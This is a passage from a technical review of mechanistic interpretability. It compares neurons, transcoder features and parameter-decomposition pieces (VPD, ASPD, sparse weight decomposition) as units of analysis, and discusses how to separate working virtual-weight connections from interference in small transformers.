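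A better test uses a layer whose true units are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE, each with 8,192 features, on one layer and compared every neuron's output vector with the most similar vector each method learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with other levels and forms of sparsity.

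This supports choosing transcoders over SAEs, but 0.709 is well short of recovering the neurons, even though the layer was already as sparse as the method assumes. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the original ones. Training a transcoder on this compressed copy would be a harder and more realistic test, because the transcoder would have to undo the mixing.

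*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features in ordinary language models are near copies of single neurons. Each such feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the same directions as the corresponding vectors of one neuron. The paper examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, these neuron features made up a minority of features but typically about half of the activations. They were rare in early layers.

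The paper then compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP to see whether the two respond alike to small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone reached the same score. All the other features together reached only about 0.05, so they explain almost nothing about the layer's response to small changes, although they help to predict its output.

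Transcoder features also depend more on chance. Two training runs of the same million-feature transcoder, with different random starting points, had only about 22,000 features in common, and nearly half of these were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting the positive and negative sides of each separately. In a second experiment, the encoder vectors started at the directions of neurons instead of at random. Training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features whose encoder vectors resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Transcoders can therefore be equally accurate and still divide a layer into very different units, so we can't infer from their accuracy which units the model uses.

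The Jacobian test gives equal weight to all directions of the input, including those in which real text hardly varies, and it reveals little about large changes such as switching a feature off. Its score therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.8. The detailed results also come only from single-layer transcoders. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the researchers found that the more a feature relied on its links to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron. This suggests that those links don't follow the original model, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

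Transcoders find some things that neurons miss. In the paper's test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the passage that most activated the best-matching unit contained the phrase in about three quarters of cases for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded more specifically to the colour. It is uncertain whether the model uses these features or whether they only describe its activity well.

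Neurons and transcoder features can give similar results when both are studied on the same task. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. Transcoders for that layer contained near copies of these neurons, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect.

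One proposed remedy is to add the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's to the training loss. This would penalise a transcoder for responding differently from the MLP to changes in the input, even when their outputs agree. With existing transcoders, researchers can check whether a feature reappears in a second training run and whether it copies a single neuron. A feature that neither reappears nor copies a neuron needs stronger support from interventions before it can serve as a step in an explanation.

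## Third choice of unit: pieces of the weight matrices

A transcoder is a separate network with its own weights, so it can reproduce an MLP's output by a different mechanism. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing up the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which should matter on any one input. The strictest version of the method has so far worked on a small language model, and versions that work on larger models drop some of its requirements.

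### The case for using the model's own weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that using a transcoder means guessing how the model computes. A transcoder is wider than the MLP it replaces and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can carry out computations that the original layer could not. Any selection of pieces of the weights adds up to weights that the original architecture could have had, so that architecture could still carry out the resulting computation. The model also keeps its neurons and their nonlinearity. The same method works for attention layers, since they also consist of weight matrices.

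The approach assumes that a network doesn't use all of its weights on every input. Part of a matrix has no effect if it reads from a direction that is absent from the input, or if it feeds only ReLU neurons that stay off. Weights that the model tends to use on the same inputs may belong to one mechanism. To find such mechanisms, Bushnaq and Braun's team trains the pieces to meet four requirements:

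1. The pieces sum to the original weights.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for the output on any one input.
3. The other pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) introduced most of these ideas in 2025 and was tested mainly on toy models. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the computation needed by using smaller pieces and learning which ones matter by removing pieces at random. In 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) also removed pieces chosen to do as much damage as possible.

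### How VPD divides a matrix

VPD writes a weight matrix W as

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product u_c v_cᵀ is a matrix of rank one. Given an input x, it computes the dot product v_c · x and multiplies u_c by the result. For example, if v_c is (1, −1) and u_c is (2, 0, 1), the input (3, 1) gives a dot product of 2 and an output of (4, 0, 2). A piece of W_in therefore reads one direction of the residual stream and can write to the inputs of many neurons. A piece of W_out reads a combination of neurons and writes one direction back to the stream. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

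The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces plus Δ always equal the original weight matrix exactly. To keep Δ from doing any real computation, VPD treats it as unimportant on every input and penalizes its size.

A second network looks at the model's activations and assigns every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Training then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r

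where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully in place. A piece with g = 0 is multiplied by r, so it may be present, absent or anything in between. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the altered model's output probabilities close to the original ones. It measures the gap by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

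There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so VPD draws some values of r at random and finds others by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting r to increase the KL divergence. This adversarial search looks for a combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does affect the output.

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be a much weaker test. If two pieces write opposite vectors that cancel, removing both changes nothing, but both matter because removing only one leaves the other uncancelled. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a worthless decomposition that passes the weaker test. It has a separate piece for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text alone, and it marks all the other pieces as unimportant there. This decomposition is a lookup table and doesn't explain how the model works. It fails when pieces made for other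 texts are partly present.

The stricter requirement should also make it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

A rank-one piece can still be too complicated, since it might serve two unrelated purposes depending on whether v_c · x is positive or negative. VPD therefore applies a larger penalty per use to pieces that are used often. Leaving out constants, the penalty for a piece with importance 1 on n tokens in a batch is n log₂(1 + n). A piece that matters on 6 tokens has a penalty of about 16.8, while two pieces that matter on 3 tokens each have a total penalty of 12. Training thus favours splitting the two purposes into separate pieces, as long as those pieces can still be removed in any combination.

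### A decomposed language model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

The network that assigns the importances is much larger than the model. Based on its stated dimensions, its eight transformer layers alone have about 400 million parameters. Nobody has interpreted this network, so researchers can interpret the pieces but don't know how it predicts when each one matters.

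The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text, and the pieces without the remainder had almost the same loss, 2.72. Randomly reducing the unimportant pieces raised the loss to 2.84. Multiplying each piece by its importance raised it to 2.99, which the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. The pieces marked as important therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but miss some of what it learned later.

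To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss increased. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the loss less than either single-layer or cross-layer transcoders, whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or active parameters. But VPD had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. When the methods were trained on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, so the first comparison is weak evidence that pieces of weights are more efficient units than transcoder features. VPD still held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

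To test how easy the pieces were to interpret, the team showed a language model several passages that activated a unit and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD pieces scored about as well as features from transcoders trained layer by layer, provided the test ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD and transcoders differed more clearly in feature splitting. Larger SAEs and transcoders tend to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, so the number of features depends partly on how many the researcher allows. When the team gave VPD between half and four times the original number of pieces, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, counting those active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their features whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

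The removal requirement explains this result. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow versions, random removals would leave several of them partly switched on, and their combined output would be too large. A stable number of pieces rules out one kind of arbitrary choice, but a different training objective could still divide the same weights differently.

### Closing a bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">" as the next token. To find out how it makes this prediction, the researchers kept the pieces fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial removals. This left 158 pieces. They then estimated each piece's direct effect on every later one by multiplying its activation and importance by a gradient that excludes paths through other pieces.

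The two largest direct contributions to ">" came from one W_out piece in layer 2 and one in layer 3, counting from 0. Removing just one of them from the original model cut the probability of ">" to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which, and removing both cut it to 0.046. With both removed, the model gave higher probability to other closing symbols, so its output still reflected that something was open but not which kind of bracket.

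The two pieces partly work in series. The one in layer 2 raises the score of ">" directly, but it also feeds two W_in pieces in layer 3, which in turn feed the W_out piece in that layer. One of the two W_in pieces responds to closing symbols in general.

The MLPs get their information about the opening bracket through attention. Layer-1 attention carries this information forward to the "v", partly because it routinely attends to recent tokens. The information then helps trigger a more specific search for an opening bracket in layer 2. When the team removed the circuit's layer-2 attention output pieces at the "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. Attention in layer 3 mattered much less. Removing all but one of its output pieces in the circuit lowered the probability of ">" only to 0.498.

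The researchers also looked for a circuit by switching off everything unimportant at once, without random or adversarial removals. The 14 pieces they found predicted ">" on their own but failed completely under adversarial removal. A second example shows why such a circuit can mislead. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces alone raised this to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when adversarial removal left some of the other pieces partly in place. The six pieces can produce "her" but can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. The larger circuit of 150 pieces still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same test.

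Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits probably have this problem. For example, Arora and colleagues tested their circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama by changing all the other neurons together. Adversarial removal might show that many more neurons are involved.

The bracket circuit is incomplete. The researchers labelled most of its pieces from the text that activates them, but could not interpret some. As in a transcoder's attribution graph, the connections apply only to this prompt, and they don't show how pieces combine at the neurons between them.

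### Rewriting emoticons by hand

Because the pieces are part of the model's weights, researchers can edit them directly. The team found six W_out pieces in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the u_c of one piece with a multiple of the direction that raises the score of the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o". A rule that always put "o" after a colon would have disrupted ordinary text.

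They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. Each training example contained an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. With only 10 examples, LoRA caused fewer unwanted changes near emoticons than the hand edit did, but more in text generally. With 947 examples, LoRA caused fewer in both cases.

The edit therefore shows that a piece can be changed with a predictable result, but not that this is the best way to change a model. The comparison somewhat understates VPD's usefulness, because the researchers used the VPD piece to find the training examples for LoRA. But they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. A behaviour that depends on many shared pieces would be harder to edit.

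### Where VPD falls short

Removing pieces marked as unimportant can still change the output drastically if an adversarial search chooses the combination. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, but 25 after 160 and 40 after 320.

But complete resistance may be the wrong goal. If features overlap slightly, many unused pieces each make a small, irrelevant contribution, and a thorough search can find a combination whose contributions add up. Ruling out every such case could exclude explanations that are accurate in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough. They suggest judging by the removals and inputs that researchers will actually use, so the standard depends partly on the study's purpose.

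The number of pieces in use also varies across layers. Layer 1 has only 848, compared with 3,709 in layer 0, 1,943 in layer 2 and 3,472 in layer 3. Layer 1 might do simpler work, or the decomposition might have missed some of what it does, and the counts alone can't show which. The bracket example shows that layer 1 affects the output, since removing its attention output pieces at the "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015.

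VPD has no general measure of how simple a piece is, so it uses rank and frequency of use as substitutes. It also minimises the number of weights involved in a computation, which does not guarantee that the computation is easy to describe, because even a few pieces could still interact in a complicated way at the neurons.

### Linking pieces to activation features

VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, a signal that must pass back through every later layer. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that this is why VPD has been hard to use on larger models. They also point out that a matrix can be divided in many ways, and that one can't tell from the weights alone which division matches what the model does.

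Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE on the residual stream together with the weight pieces. Each SAE feature also acts as a switch for one piece. The output of the matrix is then approximately

y ≈ the sum of (v_c · x) u_c over all c whose feature is active

Training optimizes reconstruction of both the residual stream and the matrix's own output y, so it doesn't depend on later layers. A transcoder-style version uses one vector to determine both whether a unit is active and how strongly, while ASPD learns these separately.

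The team applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 pieces in each. To rank possible connections, they multiplied the dot product of one piece's u and a later piece's v by the earlier piece's average contribution while the later one is active. In the layer-7 MLP, they followed information about news organisations:

1. Features for organisations such as NBC and Fox in the residual stream interact strongly with W_in piece 2535, which is active in passages about NBC, ABC and Fox.
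2. Of all the W_out pieces, number 3885 has the strongest interaction with piece 2535. It is active in news-related text more broadly.
3. Piece 3885 interacts strongly with later features for news, papers and tabloids.

Cao and colleagues interpret this as a step from particular broadcasters to the general idea of news. That is plausible, but the basic score has no term for the GELU between W_in and W_out, so it could miss an interaction that depends on what else is active, as expanded weights did in InceptionV1. They had stronger evidence for an attention circuit that identifies which of two people receives something. When they removed a pair of pieces from the weights, the attention pattern they had attributed to that pair largely disappeared.

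They also compared ASPD with their own runs of VPD on one matrix in each of three models. In the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.2, ASPD scored 0.68 on GPT-2 small, 0.62 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 on Qwen-3-8B, while VPD scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22. Ignoring low importances, as VPD's developers recommend, raised its score on GPT-2 small to 0.53 but hardly helped on the other two. This suggests VPD does not yet work well on large models. But its developers had decomposed a whole model at once, so testing it on a single matrix may understate its performance.

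ASPD's edits were also more precise than VPD's. The team removed the pieces with the largest estimated effect on a chosen SAE feature. On Qwen-3-8B, the chosen feature's share of the total change across all features was 6.7 times larger than when they removed random pieces. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9. Even with ASPD, the chosen feature accounted for only about 5% of the total change.

ASPD drops two of VPD's four requirements. Its pieces need not sum to the original weights, and training does not test whether unused pieces can be removed in any combination. It therefore shares some of the transcoder's weakness of matching outputs without necessarily matching the mechanism. The team tried adding VPD's objectives to the transcoder-style version, but on Qwen-3-8B the removal objective cut its odd-one-out score from 0.60 to 0.22. They still think this objective could help prevent feature splitting,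 but have not found a good way to include it in ASPD.

### Pieces with few connections

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the individual pieces sparse instead of limiting how many are active. It too approximates a matrix by a sum of products u_c v_cᵀ, but most entries of u_c and v_c are zero, so each piece reads from only a few of the matrix's inputs and writes to only a few of its outputs. All the pieces are present on every input, so the method needs no second network to choose among them.

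The team fits the pieces to match the matrix's outputs on a small sample of activations. They then choose and test a circuit for a particular task much as Arora and colleagues did with neurons. To test it, they set either the unselected or the selected pieces to their average activations.

For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, the method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens of text, while transcoders and a modified form of VPD needed about a million. On four tasks, circuits made of sparse pieces needed fewer connections to have the same effect on the answer as circuits from other versions that predicted text equally well. The pattern held for one matrix in Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B.

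This measure favours a method that limits connections directly. An ordinary rank-one piece of GPT-2 small's W_out can have 3,840 connections, one for each of 3,072 neurons and 768 dimensions of the residual stream. To test whether sparsity explained the advantage, Yan and colleagues also split the matrix exactly into rank-one pieces without requiring any zeros, and the circuits built from these pieces needed more connections. But fewer connections don't necessarily make a piece easier to understand. A short list of neurons is useful if the neurons have clear meanings, but individual dimensions of the residual stream have no clear meanings.

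Some of the pieces have recognisable roles. For the greater-than task, the team examined the two highest-ranked pieces in each of three layers of GPT-2 small. In ordinary text, four of the six responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names.

The method can also work from the weights alone, without any sample text. With 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, this version had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But the version fitted to activations disturbed the model's predictions less. A closer match to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions, because errors matter less in directions that the model rarely uses.

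When the team replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries on about 20.6 million tokens lowered it to 3.44, whereas training a comparable sparse model from scratch took 2.9 billion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the entries are no longer fitted only to match the original weights, so a circuit in the replacement may not be one that the original model uses. The pieces can also change with the fitting data, the starting point and the degree of sparsity, so they aren't the only way to divide the matrix.

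### Strictness and scale

The three methods have shown different things at different sizes:

| Method | Largest model decomposed in full | Largest model in which its developers tested one matrix | Do the pieces sum to the original weights? | Does training test removal in any combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million parameters, 4 layers | None | Yes, with a remainder | Yes, by random and adversarial sampling |
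| ASPD | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Qwen-3-8B | Not required | No |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-27B | Approximately, before fine-tuning | No |

The result on a 27-billion-parameter model involves a single matrix, so it shows that the fitting procedure scales but doesn't trace a computation through the model. The VPD model is far smaller, but its developers traced a prediction from the input tokens to the output and tested the circuit against adversarial removals.

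Sparse Weight Decomposition can find candidate circuits for a particular task with little compute, while ASPD is more useful for studying what a piece reads and writes. Both produce hypotheses that still need testing in the original weights. Adversarial removal could be a further test for either method, since it only requires a set of units and a claim about which ones don't matter.

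## Telling working connections from interference

Neurons, transcoder features and pieces of weight matrices interact through the residual stream, so researchers can compute a virtual weight between any two of them. A large virtual weight often links two unrelated features, so ranking a feature's virtual weights by size is not a reliable way to explain it. Researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such weights would exist even if a transcoder had found the right features, because the features would still share the stream's dimensions.

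### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example has three features and two dimensions. Suppose a later layer needs a copy of each feature, so each feature should have a connection of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other two. The model can store the features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0)

d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the later layer reads along the same directions, the virtual weight from feature i to copy j is d_i · d_j.

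| | Desired connections to copies 1, 2 and 3 | Actual connections to copies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 |

The desired matrix has rank 3, meaning that no row is a combination of the other two. The actual matrix is a product that passes through two dimensions, so its rank is at most 2, and its third row is minus the sum of the first two. Choosing other directions would not help, because a 3-by-3 matrix with zeros everywhere off the diagonal has rank 3 unless a diagonal entry is also zero. The model could therefore remove all the unwanted connections only by dropping a feature.

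If each copy passes through a ReLU, the unwanted connections of −0.5 do no damage when only one feature is on. With only feature 1 on, the copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. But when features 1 and 2 are on together, the copies receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the connections reduce both features to half strength. If features are sparse, two are rarely on together.

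In a larger model, unwanted connections can be as large as useful ones. Suppose feature A excites a later feature with a weight of 2, and the direction of an unrelated feature C has a dot product of 0.3 with A's. C then has a connection of 0.6 to that later feature, which may be larger than C's useful connections.

Overlap between features can help a model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that small autoencoders can arrange correlated features so that each one helps reconstruct the others. This happened in networks with few dimensions and in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. A virtual weight between two related features may therefore be useful even if it only exists because their directions overlap.

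### Reweighting by joint activity

Ameisen and colleagues found interference in the virtual weights of their cross-layer transcoders. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear connection to games. Some pairs of features had large virtual weights between them but were never active together.

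The team therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how active its two features are at the same time. For a virtual weight V_ij from feature i to a later feature j, with activations a_i and a_j, they defined

ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] V_ij

TWERA_ij = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) V_ij

Here E is an average over many tokens of text, and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution of feature i to feature j, counting only tokens on which j is active. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which j is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic.

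For example, suppose j has a virtual weight of 5 from feature A and 0.5 from feature B. If A is never active at the same time as j, its TWERA is 0. If B always has an activation of 2 when j is active, its TWERA is 1, so B ranks above A. For the game feature, reordering the connections by TWERA removed many unrelated features from the top of the list but kept another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee.

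TWERA misses inhibition. A feature that reliably switches j off is never active together with j, so it gets a score of zero however important it is. The score also depends heavily on the activity statistics. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values, so besides removing large interference weights, the method can give a high score to a feature that is often active with j but barely affects it.

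Golimblevskaia and colleagues also object that TWERA depends on the choice of text. Their own method, WeightLens, gave validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. But it starts from unusually large virtual weights, so it misses important connections with smaller weights.

### Defining interference in a toy model

To judge a filter, researchers need a case in which they know which connections are real. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used a network like the three-feature example but with 100 features in 20 dimensions. It computes

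h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

so its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The network's task is to copy its input, so the real connections are the ones on the diagonal.

The note considers two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the corresponding weight in an ideal network that has enough dimensions for all its features. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it the same. The second definition doesn't require knowing the ideal network, so researchers can also apply it to a language model.

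When the team trained a second network from a different random starting point, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had earlier seen a similar pattern in two copies of a one-layer language model. Comparing two copies may therefore be another way to recognise interference, although it requires training the model twice and matching the features between the copies.

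In the copying network, a cutoff on size would separate most of the real weights from the rest. The team therefore trained another network on a harder task, imitating a random sparse layer, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they do for some features of language models. The researchers ranked the weights by size, by two measures similar to ERA and TWERA, and by how often each weight had any effect, then compared the rankings with each weight's effect on the loss. The results looked much more promising when the researchers measured the total benefit of the weights a ranking kept, rather than the number of real weights it found. They call the work very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting.

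Shi and colleagues also question parameter decomposition's assumption that a compressed network's weights are the sum of the weights they replace. Suppose two features each need multiplying by 2, and the network stores them in one dimension with opposite signs. A single weight of 2 then serves both, whereas adding the two original weights would give 4. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate useful connections from interference when the interference is known.

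Interference weights are still part of the model, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Researchers who study unusual or deliberately hostile inputs have more reason to account for them.

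### Expanding a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is an exact product of fixed matrices. It is also small enough that few of its units have unclear meanings. Its inputs are tokens and positions and its outputs are next-token scores, so only the MLP needed a transcoder, which has 4,096 features.

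The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and a text can have 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Writing out every connection between inputs, features and next-token scores gives six groups of virtual weights:

| What the weights connect | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to next-token scores, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to transcoder features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder features to next-token scores | 16.8 million |
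| Inputs to next-token scores, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to transcoder features, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, to determine where the four heads attend | 104.9 million |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights. With the transcoder's errors added back, the expanded version produces exactly the same outputs as the original.

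The team's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although each of its three paths to the output gives its highest score to a different token: " Mrs" for the direct path from the current input, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

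The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight doesn't seem to reflect an obscure pattern there. A bad choice of features is also an unlikely explanation, because the weight connects two tokens.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

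effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

The vector a lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token. Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. Variance is a natural choice because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight.

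For a weight w that affects the score of a single token j, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source and p_j is the predicted probability of token j. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. The smaller weight is nearly 18,000 times as effective. A large weight to a token that other paths have already ruled out makes almost no difference.

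Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. For a weight to a single token's score, the change on each prediction is

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if j is the correct next token. If w is positive and j is never correct, the logarithm is always negative and nothing offsets it. Removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" therefore lowers the loss every time "IN" appears, if only slightly. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". In a ranking by effectiveness, the top places go to plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

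Effectiveness takes much less computation to measure than helpfulness. The team computed it for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. A single weight usually helps some predictions and hurts others, so finding out whether it helps on average takes a lot of text. The team measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for the random samples.

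### How far the rankings can be trusted

The size of a virtual weight sometimes indicates whether it is a working connection. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and the strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script. These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the list. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, although some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

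A third feature responds strongly to newlines, mostly in blocks of code. Its largest positive weights, which come from positions in the text, are misleading for another reason. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount, so these weights are not good evidence that the feature tracks position. The effective weights include strong negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention provides similar evidence of code at newlines and at other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding strongly to the other whitespace.

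ERA and TWERA would tend to miss these negative weights, because the weights mainly keep the feature off. For connections to features, Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating what the feature's activation would be without the weight. If the feature would switch on, the weight counts as effective. For most other weights, effectiveness agrees closely with the earlier measures, and the team does not consider the new formula a major advance.

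To check the overall pattern, the researchers measured helpfulness for 1,111 weights from all six groups. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, as expected. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but only helpful ones were at the top. In every group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A high rank is therefore good evidence that a connection matters, but it's hard to tell from a middling rank whether a connection helps.

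### How many weights are left

The team then removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every stage. But the 15% that remained still amounted to about 50 million of the 331 million weights. When the team kept only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance suffered badly.

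A better ranking might allow more pruning, so the researchers estimated how many weights they would have to keep even with a perfect one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. This figure includes many weights with tiny effects, some of which may be positive only by chance. When the researchers counted only those whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of percent of the sample still remained.

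A more informative measure is how few weights account for most of the benefit. By summing the positive helpfulness values in the sample, the team estimated that the most helpful 2.43% of weights would preserve 90% of the total and the top 13.6% would preserve 99%. For the whole model, that is about 8 million and 45 million weights. Even 8 million is nearly three times the original 2.9 million parameters, but 8 million meaningful connections might be easier to understand than 2.9 million parameters that have no clear meaning individually.

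These estimates rely on removing one weight at a time, but the effect of removing millions together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank units by their joint effect. At each training step, their method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring units, and adjusts the scores to improve the result. This produces one ranking for circuits of every size. The method led a public benchmark for finding circuits, and they also used it to rank a model's ordinary weights. Applying it to virtual weights would require a score for each one, and their number grows with the square of the number of features.

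Turner and colleagues doubt that any ranking will produce a small, readable model from these virtual weights. By ranking weights by effectiveness, they can already prune the model to about as many weights as seem helpful, so a better ranking would have little interference left to remove. They think the problem is the choice of units.

The number of connections a computation needs can depend on which units are used to describe it. The team suggests that the model might group tokens by language or part of speech, or learn that tokens that end a word are followed by tokens that begin one. If 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one, connecting every pair takes a million weights. An intermediate feature for "a new word starts here" would reduce this to 2,000. All million direct weights could be helpful, so no filter for helpful weights would reveal the simpler description.

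This argument is convincing for the units the team used, but it doesn't show that better units exist. The transcoder had several polysemantic features, and the attention heads probably had more than one function too, so improving both kinds of unit might reduce the number of connections. The loss was also still falling when training stopped. In a larger model, connections pass through more layers and normalisation, and computing either measure for all of them would take too much compute. Parameter decomposition offers different units, but Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between them because they also interact through the residual stream.

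### Training transcoders with few connections

Instead of filtering connections after training, researchers can train features that need fewer of them. Drori (2025), in the forum post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, added a mask M of zeros and ones to the virtual weights V. Leaving out biases, the activations of later features are

f_later = σ(the sum of (M ⊙ V) f_earlier over all earlier layers)

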